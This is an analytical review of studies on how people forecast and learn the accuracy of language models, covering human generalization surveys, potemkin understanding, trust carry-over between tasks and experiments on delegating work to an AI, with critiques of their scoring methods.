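- "Volume" is the size of the task. Ten easy sums that must all be right are harder than one easy sum, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. This is the effect of size that may have strengthened the correlations in the *Nature* study.

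A separate "unguessability" score, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the format makes it to get the answer right by chance, so multiple-choice questions score lower than open ones.

A language model applies the rubrics, because doing it by hand would take far too long. The researchers used it to rate 16,108 items from existing benchmarks on the 18 scales, which gave 289,944 ratings. They compared its ratings with people's and found good agreement. *Scales++* (2025), a paper on choosing smaller sets of test questions, uses GPT-4o to rate questions on 16 of the scales.

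To predict how a model will do on a new item, the researchers first run it on the annotated items. For each scale, they plot its success rate against the level of demand and summarize the curve as an ability level. In their simplest illustration, with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The item's demand exceeds the model's ability on the second scale, so they predict failure and can attribute it to that scale.

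The actual predictions come from an "assessor", a small statistical model that learns from the annotated items how combinations of demand levels relate to the tested model's right and wrong answers. For a new item, a language model rates the demands using the rubrics, and the assessor converts the ratings into a probability that the tested model will succeed. Like a person's forecast, this applies to a single item, but the link between demands and success comes from the tested model's record rather than from an assumption about what people find hard.

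Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They compared it with two other automatic methods, one trained on numerical representations of the questions' text and one that fine-tunes a language model to make the predictions. The demand scales gave better forecasts, and the advantage was greatest for kinds of task and whole benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. Forecasting in these unfamiliar cases is harder, but it is also more useful because users' questions rarely match a benchmark.

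The abilities also changed in different ways as models developed. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models such as o1 gained in quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds. A user who had learned which questions a large older model answers reliably could therefore misjudge a smaller reasoning model, which might be better at logic and worse at obscure facts.

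A person can't apply the method in her head while deciding whether to ask a question. Each new model first has to answer a set of annotated items, though the researchers offer a smaller set that gives consistent results. They compared the method only with other automatic predictors, so they don't show how much better its forecasts are than an experienced user's. The forecasts are also probabilities, so a model can get one of two items with identical profiles right and the other wrong, particularly if its answer depends on the phrasing, as it did in the *Nature* study.

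## Generalizing from one observed answer: a survey of 19,000 judgements

A user who has just watched a chatbot solve a problem can use that answer, as well as how hard the next problem looks, to predict whether it will solve the next one. She may expect it to solve similar or easier problems, or she may decide that the answer is irrelevant to her next question. Vafa and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 inferences of this kind and used them to estimate how well eight models would perform if people chose the questions.

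A person's prior belief about question x is b(x|f), and her posterior belief, once she has seen model f's response to x′, is b(x|x′, f). The human generalization function determines how far the second differs from the first:

Δ(x|x′, f) = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f)

Suppose a participant gives a model a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism correctly, then lowers her forecast to 45% after seeing it fail a chemistry question. The change in her forecast, Δ, is −15 points. The same inference may be correct about one model and wrong about another. The researchers call a model "aligned" with the human generalization function to the extent that people's inferences about it are correct.

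### How the survey worked

The questions came from two benchmarks. MMLU has 57 sets of exam-style questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them, such as working out which positions football players hold after several swaps. The researchers used 22 of its tasks, leaving out six that they thought people would struggle to understand. They also dropped questions longer than 750 characters, which left 16,347.

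The participants were English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had to pass two comprehension checks and then judged 15 pairs of questions. They received $2.50, and the median time was 12 minutes. The survey never named the model, so participants had to rely on their general impression of language models and the one response they saw between their two forecasts.

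In the first stage, which had 8,805 responses, most participants gave the same estimate before and after seeing the model's answer. This is understandable, since the researchers had paired the questions at random, and few people would expect a correct answer about a television sitcom to show whether a model can do arithmetic.

The 16,347 questions make about 267 million ordered pairs, so random sampling would have spent most of the budget on pairs like this. The researchers sampled with a "bandit", a method that uses the results so far to choose what to sample next. After each of seven stages, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth it ranked highest and the rest from the other pairs, and the share of pairs that changed beliefs rose.

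These seven stages produced 18,480 judgements. The researchers then collected a separate test set of 492 pairs, had at least eight people judge each one, and recorded the majority response. The published total of 18,972 includes only the majority response for each test pair, so people made more than 22,000 individual judgements, which implies about 1,500 participants.

The dataset can't be used to estimate how often people change their minds in ordinary use, because of the bandit. The random first stage can't be used for this either, because successive questions in a real conversation are usually about the same subject.

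### Which answers changed people's beliefs

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. The researchers used BERT to estimate the probability that a person's belief would change for 10,000 random pairs, once assuming the language model had answered x′ correctly and once assuming it had not. The average was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs because BERT was trained on data in which changes were unusually common, but the participants' judgements also changed more often after wrong answers.

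This asymmetry isn't necessarily a bias. A person who already expects the model to succeed learns less from a success than from a failure. If she thinks it has a 60% chance of getting x′ right and follows the laws of probability, her expected change in belief about x is zero. That belief must then fall 1.5 times as far after a wrong answer as it rises after a right one (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5). Participants may also not bother to report small rises.

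The relative difficulty of the questions also seems to matter. BERT predicts that people will rarely change their forecast for a complex chemistry question after seeing a model answer a basic question about color correctly, but that they are more likely to change it if the model gets the color question wrong. Human projection would lead to this pattern, since a person who fails at something easy will probably fail at something hard. Some participants explained their answers in similar terms. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", and another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

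The researchers tested how well various methods could predict whether people's beliefs about x would change.

| Method | What it learned from | AUC on the 492 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | Whether the model got x′ right | 0.60 |
| Simple regression | The same, plus whether x and x′ are from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | Ten examples in the prompt | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | Ten examples in the prompt | 0.64 |
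| Llama-2 7B | Training on the survey data | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 13B | Training on the survey data | 0.79 |
| BERT | Training on the survey data | 0.81 |

People therefore generalize consistently enough for a program to learn the pattern from the text of the questions. Much of the pattern is simple, since the second regression reaches 0.69 without using the text.

BERT's AUC of 0.81 probably overstates how well it would do on ordinary pairs, because the researchers used BERT's own predictions to choose the test set. They took two thirds of the pairs from the top 1% of its ranking and one third from the bottom 1%, aiming for an even balance between pairs that change beliefs and pairs that don't. Of the final pairs, 43% changed beliefs. If all of these came from the top group, a method that used only each pair's group would have an AUC of 0.79, just below BERT's. Extreme pairs that BERT picked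 are also likely to suit it better than the other methods.

BERT did better than GPT-4, and Vafa and colleagues suggest this is because larger language models have lost some of the information needed to predict human generalization. The comparison isn't a fair test of size, because BERT trained on thousands of survey responses, while GPT-4 was given ten. The two Llama models trained on the same data, and the larger one did better. The prompt printed in the appendix also contradicts itself. In it, the model answered the first question correctly, but then the question is whether confidence should change after the model "answered Question 1 incorrectly". If the real prompts had the same mistake, it would have harmed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most, because the trained models could learn to ignore it.

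### When people choose the questions

These predictions are about whether beliefs change, and don't show whether the new beliefs are accurate. To study that, Vafa and colleagues consider what happens when people use their beliefs to decide what to ask. They measure a model's performance by

Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the model's response to x is correct and 0 if it isn't, and h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x. The model affects the result twice, through the questions it gets right and through the questions people decide to send it.

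In the example of the two mathematics models, the weaker one receives only arithmetic questions, so its sum is 1. The stronger one receives all three kinds of question and fails single-variable calculus, so its sum is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 67%. If both models were scored with the same weights, the stronger one could never score lower, because it gets right everything that the weaker one does.

The general proof uses an extreme case that nobody would create deliberately. A user sends the stronger model only a question z that it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question z′ that it gets right. The stronger model then scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1.

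The measure also doesn't account for how much work the user delegates. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. With the weaker model, she gets 100 right answers and has to do the other 200 questions herself. With the stronger one, she gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer saves her one minute and a wrong one wastes c minutes, the weaker model saves her 100 minutes and the stronger one saves her 200 − 100c. The stronger model is better for her if c is less than 1.

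### GPT-4 at two levels of risk

To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues use a score that can make errors more costly than missed opportunities. For a single question it is

ℓ = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's belief after seeing the response to x′, and y is 1 if the model gets x right and 0 if it gets it wrong. If the model is right, the score is the belief. If the model is wrong, the score is the person's doubt, 1 − b, multiplied by α. For example, a belief of 70% scores 0.7 if the model is right and 0.3α if it is wrong. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

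Under this weighting, a user should delegate when b > α(1 − b), or equivalently when b > α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% if α is 1, but if α is 99, she should delegate only when she is more than 99% sure.

The researchers drew 500 random pairs of questions and tested eight models, all from 2023.

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
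| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models can't answer. MIT's news article *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) goes further, reporting that more capable models tend to do worse than smaller ones in high-stakes situations.

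### Why the high-stakes result is weak

The scores at the 99% threshold are very close together, and the published table gives no margins of error. The beliefs are estimates, because nobody asked people about these 500 pairs. The researchers instead used BERT to predict whether each belief would change. If BERT predicted no change, they kept the prior belief. Otherwise, they adjusted the belief toward the average that participants had reported after seeing a right or a wrong answer. The appendix doesn't give the prior they used for questions that no participant had rated.

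A larger problem is the score itself. Let p be the share of questions that the model gets right, B₁ the average belief about those questions, and B₀ the average belief about the questions it gets wrong. The score is then

[p·B₁ + α(1 − p)(1 − B₀)] / [p + α(1 − p)]

When α is very large, the terms without α hardly matter. The factor α(1 − p) then cancels, leaving 1 − B₀, which is people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. The score therefore no longer depends on how many questions the model gets wrong.

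At α = 99, these models are close to that limit. For a model that gets 75% of questions right, wrong answers carry 97% of the weight. From their scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, it follows that people's estimated belief that the model would answer correctly, on questions it got wrong, averaged about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca.

The full table of published scores has two more columns, labeled 90% and 95%, but the formula reproduces them only if the thresholds are 95% and 98%, the labels on a similar table in the appendix. With those thresholds, GPT-4's four scores fit an accuracy of about 75% and an average estimated belief of about 63%, whether its answer is right or wrong. The estimated forecasts are therefore about the same for questions GPT-4 gets right and questions it gets wrong, which isn't surprising when x and x′ are random questions from 79 different tasks.

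If forecasts carry so little information, the 50% column mostly measures how often each model was right. Suppose people gave every answer from every model a 62% chance of being right. A model that was right 35% of the time would score 0.35 × 0.62 + 0.65 × 0.38, or 0.46, and one that was right 75% of the time would score 0.56. These are close to the actual scores for Alpaca and GPT-4, so GPT-4's lead at this threshold doesn't necessarily mean that people understood it better.

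The reversal at the 99% threshold can happen even when people's forecasts are as good as their information allows. Suppose a person sees one answer from a model that is equally likely to be a weaker one that gets 35% of questions right or a stronger one that gets 75% right. By Bayes' rule, she should forecast a 62% chance that the model gets the next question right if its first answer was right, and a 46% chance if it was wrong. Applying the researchers' score to these forecasts gives the following results.

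| Model | Average belief | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 35% of the time | 52% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Right 75% of the time | 58% | 0.54 | 0.42 |

As in the real data, the stronger model is ahead at 50% and behind at 99%, even though this person has made no mistake. The stronger model is more likely to get the first question right, which correctly makes her more confident in its next answer. But that answer is sometimes wrong, and the score at the higher threshold depends almost entirely on those wrong answers. The published reversal is therefore not enough to show that people overgeneralize from the successes of larger models.

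The ranking also changes if models are compared by the total penalty for users' mistakes instead of the share of possible credit. Suppose the penalty is 1 for not relying on a right answer and 99 for relying on a wrong one, and people rely on each answer with a probability equal to their belief that it is right. Using the accuracy implied by the published scores, GPT-4's average penalty is about 16 per question. Alpaca's accuracy is harder to recover, but it is probably between 20% and 50%, which gives an average penalty of 30 to 48. GPT-4 would therefore be a much better choice for a cautious user, even though it ranks last by share of possible credit under the same weights.

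The score at this threshold also doesn't describe what a cautious user would do, because it counts every answer as partly used, in proportion to the user's belief that it will be correct. Beliefs averaged 63%, so someone who needed to be 99% sure would delegate few questions, if any, to any of these models. Useless forecasts can also score well. Someone who gave GPT-4 a 0% chance on every question would score 0.97, far above the score of any model in the table.

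The appendix repeats the comparison with a logarithmic score. GPT-4 is again the best model at 50% and the worst at 99%, and it is still the best at 95%. This adds less support than it seems to, because as α grows, the logarithmic score also comes to depend only on beliefs about the questions that the model gets wrong.

The result might also differ for a more accurate model. If people's beliefs stayed at 63%, a model that was right 95% of the time would score 0.41 at the 99% threshold, higher than all eight models in the study. GPT-4 may therefore have come last because it was better than the others but still wrong about a quarter of the time.

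These results don't show that people generalize well. The paper gives three examples in which seeing a correct answer made participants more confident that Llama-2 70B would get a second question right, but it got that question wrong. The model calculated how much of their extra income people spend, but failed at a sum with several brackets. It tracked the positions of football players correctly in one question but not in another with almost the same wording. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

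### Whether the same rule works for people

A smaller experiment in the appendix gives more direct evidence because it uses people's actual forecasts instead of BERT's estimates. The researchers collected 300 answers from 15 people to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. They then repeated the survey using answers from these people and from language models, telling participants that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which.

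The researchers grouped the forecasts into three ranges: below 30%, 30% to 70%, and above 70%. More confident forecasts about people's answers were right more often, but the link between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models' answers. Forecasts that an answer would be right and forecasts that it would be wrong both came true more often when the answer came from a person than when it came from a model.

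Participants weren't told whether an answer came from a person or a language model, so they couldn't apply one rule to people and another to machines, and the difference must come from the answers. The rule people learned from judging each other seems to fit other people better than language models. Co-author Ashesh Rambachan told MIT that "these language models don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

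The evidence is limited to two narrow subjects, 15 people's answers and 585 pairs of questions, and the authors call for a broader study. MIT's article doesn't mention these limits. All 19,000 judgements were about language models, though a reader could easily think that they included the comparison with people.

A later paper by two of the same authors, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation for the difference. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example reveals the mistake.

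The paper describes an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of examples that only f*, out of all the interpretations in F_h, marks correctly, so a person who gets every example in the keystone right must understand the concept. But a language model might have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on the keystone and differs elsewhere. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

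The researchers used definitions as their keystones because they would normally expect someone who can define a haiku to understand haikus. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts in literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, 40% when asked to edit one, and about 27% when asked whether something was an example, where guessing would fail half the time. GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that the verse didn't rhyme.

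DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the group built to reason at length, did no better overall than the others. It failed 52% of the editing tasks, tying for the worst result.

A user who sees a model define a concept well would therefore often be wrong to assume that it can apply the concept. The study didn't ask people to make that forecast, so it measures how often the inference would fail, not how often people make it. The study also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, but many students can recite a definition without being able to apply the concept, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than the argument suggests.

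In Gans's model of uneven AI ability, too, a correct answer is good evidence only about questions close to it. But in this model, how close two questions are depends on what the AI has learned, which the user can't see. Gans treats getting to know an AI as mapping where it is reliable, and shows that this is slow when questions can differ in many ways, even for a user who learns as efficiently as possible.

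### Carrying an impression from one task to another

The survey by Vafa and colleagues measured what people infer from one answer. A more recent experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), studied what they infer from one kind of task about the next. In it, 240 American adults worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on ten questions in each of three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was a script that correctly answered 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

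Participants estimated the AI's chance of being right before each task and after each question. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or accept the AI's answer without seeing it first, and then learned which answer was correct.

People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task made forecasts about 3 points higher, on average, at the start of the next, or about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. In the survey, though, seeing the answer to one question changed nobody's mind about the other in most random pairs. The difference may be because survey participants had seen one answer, while these participants had seen ten or twenty from the same assistant, and weak impressions from each could have added up. An interface that presents the AI as one assistant may also encourage people to form a general opinion of it.

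Some of the connection may come from differences between people. A person who trusts machines will tend to give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever the AI does. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but the assistant's actual accuracy is a cleaner test because they controlled it and varied the order. Accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting estimates on the next one. It had no additional effect once the analysis included people's beliefs at the end of the previous task, as expected if accuracy affected later estimates by changing those beliefs.

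*Mind the Gap!* (2025), a paper on writing with AI in several languages, describes an earlier experiment with a different design and a similar result. Some participants used an AI system that gave the best possible predictions in two unrelated tasks. Others used a system that made a systematic error in one of the tasks. Those who saw the error also trusted the system less in the other task and delegated less of it, although its predictions there were just as good.

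Someone using a real model, with no other information, should let her experience with one task influence her forecast for the next to some extent. A model's abilities in grammar, planning and reading pictures come from the same training, and models that are better at one are often better at the others. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the three tasks are unrelated, which is too strict a standard for such a user. Their experiment shows that people do carry over their experience, but it can't show how much they should, because the script fixed the accuracies.

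The experiment also tests Vafa and colleagues' assumption that people delegate according to their beliefs. Participants did delegate more often when they thought the AI was more likely to be right, but the effect was gradual, whereas a strict threshold would have made them switch from never delegating to always delegating at some point. In the analysis that included both belief in the AI and confidence in oneself, raising the belief from 50% to 90% roughly doubled the odds of delegating. A person who would delegate 60% of the time at the lower belief would do so about 76% of the time at the higher one.

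Participants who were more confident in their own ability also delegated less, even when they thought equally well of the AI. The formula for h(x|f) depends only on beliefs about the model, so it leaves out people's confidence in their own ability, which these participants seem to have weighed against their confidence in the AI. Someone who expects a model to be right 70% of the time may sensibly use it for a subject she knows nothing about and ignore it for one she knows well.

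## Whether repeated feedback corrects the forecasts

A person who uses a model every day sees many of its answers and learns how some of them turned out. This experience could correct a mistaken first impression if people draw the right lesson from it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether they do in *Human Learning about AI*. They asked people to choose 60 times between a human and an AI, and showed them after each choice whether their pick had succeeded.

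### Sixty choices between a human and an AI

The tasks were TIMSS mathematics problems, in two sets that participants could tell apart by color. The blue problems came mostly from fourth- and eighth-grade tests, and adults recruited on Prolific had solved 78% of them. The green problems came mostly from high school tests, and the adults had solved 23% of them. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 had solved 66% of each set.

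ChatGPT scored 82% on the whole collection of 414 problems. Dreyfuss and Raux picked the two sets to maximize the chance that people would overuse the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how often people overuse AI in general.

In each round, participants saw a problem, gave it to a human or to the AI, and then learned whether their pick had solved it. They earned 3 cents for each success. After 30 blue and 30 green problems in random order, they chose from four options for who would solve ten more of each color.

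| Final choice | Blue (easy) | Green (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for easy, AI for hard | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI for everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Humans for everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI for easy, humans for hard | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

The best choice was humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, but choosing the AI for everything meant only about one fewer success in 20 problems. The bonus for the final choice was at most $2, so if each success earned 10 cents, this mistake cost about 12 cents. Choosing humans for everything was a much larger mistake.

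### Why a single scale of ability leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people judge an AI as they would judge a student, by a single level of ability, and that they assume the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. A formula that is common in test scoring shows what such a person would conclude:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If human ability is set at 0, the difficulty based on human success rates is −1.27 for the easy problems and 1.21 for the hard ones.

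Suppose she starts with the best option and gives the AI only the hard problems. She sees it solve 66% of them, which requires an ability of 1.87. An AI with that ability would solve 96% of the easy problems, so she gives it those as well. If she instead starts with only the easy problems, she sees it solve 66% of them, compared with 78% for humans, and infers an ability of −0.60. She then expects it to solve only 14% of the hard problems and stops using it.

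Once she uses the AI for everything, she sees it solve 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones, which no single ability can explain. The closest fit is an ability of 0.90, which predicts 90% on the easy ones and 42% on the hard ones. Both predictions are wrong, but they are above the human rates, so she keeps using the AI for everything. If she uses humans for everything, she sees no results from the AI, so she gets no evidence against her low opinion of it.

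Economists call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. The person's choice is the best one given her belief, and her belief is the one that, among the explanations she is willing to consider, best fits the results her choice produces. More feedback doesn't help her, because she only considers explanations that assume a single ability.

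Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, using humans for everything is always an equilibrium and splitting the work never is. Using the AI for everything is an equilibrium if its success rates are high enough, which under the formula above means they must average more than the human average of 50.5% over the two kinds of problem.

By the same reasoning, people should adopt an improving AI too late and then use it too much. An AI that solved 40% of both the easy and the hard problems would already be much better than humans on the hard ones, but someone who believes in a single scale would reject it because its average was below 50.5%. Once its average passed 50.5%, they would use it for everything, including the easy problems that humans still did better.

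### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less if the AI seemed less human. They introduced it to one group as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They told the other group that it was a "black box" and avoided any comparison to a person.

In the group that met Morgan, 34% of 59 people (about 20) chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of 58 (about 9) in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the right split, compared with 73% in the black-box group. This second difference is less certain. Its p-value is 0.046 by the usual test, and it would have missed the 5% threshold if one fewer person in the black-box group had chosen the right split.

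These figures also come from a follow-up. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, registered a plan for 150 to 160 people per group and predicted that the black-box group would choose the AI for everything less often and the right split more often. In the experiment, with 150 and 159 people, only the first prediction held. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people. They then repeated the experiment with new participants and told them that the blue problems were grade school level and the green ones high school level. The evidence that the black-box description reduces overuse is stronger than the evidence that it leads people to the right split, because the second effect appeared only in the smaller follow-up with this hint.

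It is also unclear why the description made a difference, since the name, logo, typing effect and grammar all changed at once. The black-box instructions asked participants to choose between a Prolific respondent and "a black box", and Raux's plan mentions people who might suspect that the box was an AI. Participants who didn't realize this couldn't have applied what they had heard about AI and mathematics. The black-box group also began with much lower expectations than the other group, which could reduce overuse whether or not they projected less. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these starting expectations, the difference in overuse remained about 20 percentage points.

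### What the sixty rounds taught people

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked participants to estimate the success rates before the first round, halfway through and at the end. The table gives the average estimates.

| Estimated success rate | Before | Halfway | After | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morgan group** | | | | |
| AI, easy problems | 89% | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| AI, hard problems | 79% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
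| Humans, easy problems | 75% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Humans, hard problems | 53% | 49% | 48% | 23% |
| **Black-box group** | | | | |
| AI, easy problems | 75% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| AI, hard problems | 63% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Humans, easy problems | 74% | 71% | 69% | 78% |
| Humans, hard problems | 49% | 45% | 42% | 23% |

Feedback brought average estimates of the AI's success rate to within about 5 points of the truth in both groups. It improved estimates of human success on hard problems much less, and these stayed at about twice the true rate. Participants gave more than 20 of the 30 hard problems to the AI, so they saw few human attempts. The instructions had given a human success rate of 28% for one of the hard examples, but this seems to have had little effect.

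The Morgan group ended with almost the same estimates for humans and the AI on the easy problems, 72% and 71%. Someone who believed this would see no harm in choosing the AI for everything. The black-box group ended up estimating that humans were 8 points ahead, which fits with their choosing humans more often.

These averages don't fit the single-scale theory very well. A person who fully projected human difficulty would expect the AI to do far better on the easy problems than on the hard ones (90% versus 42% in the worked example). The Morgan group expected a gap of 10 points at the start and 1 point at the end. More than half of them also chose the right split, which could not last if the theory were correct. Most participants seem to have learned that the AI's success didn't depend on what people find hard, though the averages could include a minority who never learned this.

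In the original, larger run, the Morgan group showed a sign of such thinking. Participants who gave the AI a 10-point higher estimate on easy problems also gave it a higher estimate on hard problems, by 4.5 points at the start and 2.6 points at the end. In the black-box group, the link was weaker at the start and had almost disappeared by the end.

Some people may have chosen the AI for everything because of bad luck. If a participant gave 15 easy problems to humans and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the humans roughly 30% of the time, despite being 12 points worse. Sixty rounds are enough to discover that humans are bad at the hard problems, but not to reliably detect a 12-point difference on the easy ones.

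The result also depends on the AI being worse than people at easy mathematics. In the same paper, GPT-4 solved about 95% of the full collection, while the average person solved about two thirds. With a model that good, using the AI for everything would usually be right, so someone who wrongly believed in a single scale of ability would still make the right choice.

### Ten rounds of grammar, travel and pictures

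In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, described in the previous section, a script made the AI assistant right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Participants saw whether the AI's answer was correct even when they had answered the question themselves, so those who avoided the AI because they had a low opinion of it still saw how often it was right.

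Beliefs partly carried over between tasks, so someone who finished one task rating the AI at 80% would start the next about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 40%. Participants then had the ten rounds of the new task to correct for this carryover.

To judge how fast people learned, Biswas and colleagues compared their forecasts with those of an ideal learner who follows the laws of probability. The ideal learner treats her starting forecast b₀ as if it summarized n earlier answers. After s correct answers in t rounds, her forecast is

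(n·b₀ + s) / (n + t)

A large n means a participant changes her mind slowly. Biswas and colleagues estimated each participant's n by asking what she would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what she would believe if it were wrong. For example, someone who starts at 60% and says she would move to 64% after a right answer or 55% after a wrong one has an n of about 10.

If this person starts the grammar task at 70% and the AI gets three of ten questions right, the formula gives (7 + 3)/20, or 50%, which is still 20 points too high. After each result, participants' reports changed only about half as much as the formula predicts. At that rate, she would finish near 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy.

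The comparison depends on the estimates of n, and many participants' answers to the hypothetical questions didn't fit the formula. Biswas and colleagues could estimate n from the answers for only 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task, and they assumed a value of 10 for another 216.

Participants' decisions to delegate depended only weakly on these reported forecasts, as the previous section described. A result that lowered a person's forecast by 3 points would lower her chance of delegating from 60% to about 59%. Participants would need to see many failures before they noticeably changed what they delegated.

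### Not updating, or updating by too little

An average of half the ideal change could mean that people respond weakly to every result, or that they respond fully to some and ignore others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. Among the reports that changed, the average response was about 95% of the ideal, compared with 49% for all reports.

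People were more likely to change their report when the result surprised them. If they had changed a third of their reports at random, each at nearly the full rate, the average response would have been only about 31%. The actual average is higher, as expected if people mainly left their reports unchanged when the result called for a small change.

But the 95% figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because it counts only the reports that changed, which probably include the cases in which people's opinions had changed most. Rounding could also produce many unchanged reports. For example, someone whose belief rises by 2 points after each of five successes, from 60% to 70%, but who rounds to the nearest ten would report 60% twice and then 70% three times. She would seem to ignore four results and overreact to one, though she had learned steadily.

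Many of the ideal changes are so small that people may not report them. For someone with an n of 10 who already expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, a right answer should raise her forecast by less than 2 points. Few people would bother to move a slider so little, especially when rating the AI after each of 30 questions. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change in belief, or may result from rounding or fatigue.

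If people ignore most results, a running tally of the AI's successes and failures might improve their forecasts. If they notice the results but report their beliefs coarsely, the tally would change little, and studies of this kind have underestimated how well people learn.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

People could be told how accurate an AI is instead of having to learn it from experience. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this with 377 Americans and an AI that estimated people's ages from photographs (a machine-learning model, not a chatbot). In each of 160 rounds, participants judged the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw the AI's recommendation, and could revise their judgement. One group was told how the model had been trained, how often it was right overall, and how often it recommended each answer for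 people over and under 21. Participants revised their judgements in the same pattern whether or not they were told this. They made the largest revisions when the AI contradicted a confident judgement, smaller ones when they had been unsure, and almost none when it confirmed a confident judgement. The experiment measured beliefs about the photographs, not forecasts of the AI's errors, so it is only indirect evidence about whether disclosing accuracy would improve such forecasts.

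### What scripted errors leave out

In the three-task experiment, the script placed the AI's errors at random among the ten questions, so participants could not tell from a question whether the AI would get it right. They could learn only its average accuracy on each task. In the travel task, the best possible forecast was 60% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.24 and no discrimination.

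A real model's errors tend to occur on particular kinds of question. Suppose a travel assistant gets six plans out of ten right, succeeding on every plan that stays in one part of a city and failing on every plan that involves a ferry. A user who notices this can forecast each answer perfectly, with a Brier score of 0, and delegate only the plans without ferries.

Looking for such patterns did not help in the experiment. A participant who decided that the AI failed on sentences with several commas would have been wrong, because the scripted errors did not depend on commas. With a real model, a user would sometimes be right about a pattern, and looking for patterns is the main way to make better forecasts than the average score gives.

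Clustered errors also make it harder to say how much a person should change her mind. The formula for the ideal learner assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right on every question in a task. Under that assumption, a person learns too slowly if she sees the AI fail on a very unusual sentence and barely changes her forecast for the next, ordinary one. With a real model she might be right, because failure on an unusual sentence may be weak evidence about ordinary ones. Some of the apparent reluctance to update may therefore be a sensible habit from outside the laboratory.

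Scripted errors let researchers calculate an ideal forecast, because they know the true probabilities. With a real model, they would first have to find out which features of a question predict the model's errors, and those features might change with the wording of the question or the next version of the model.

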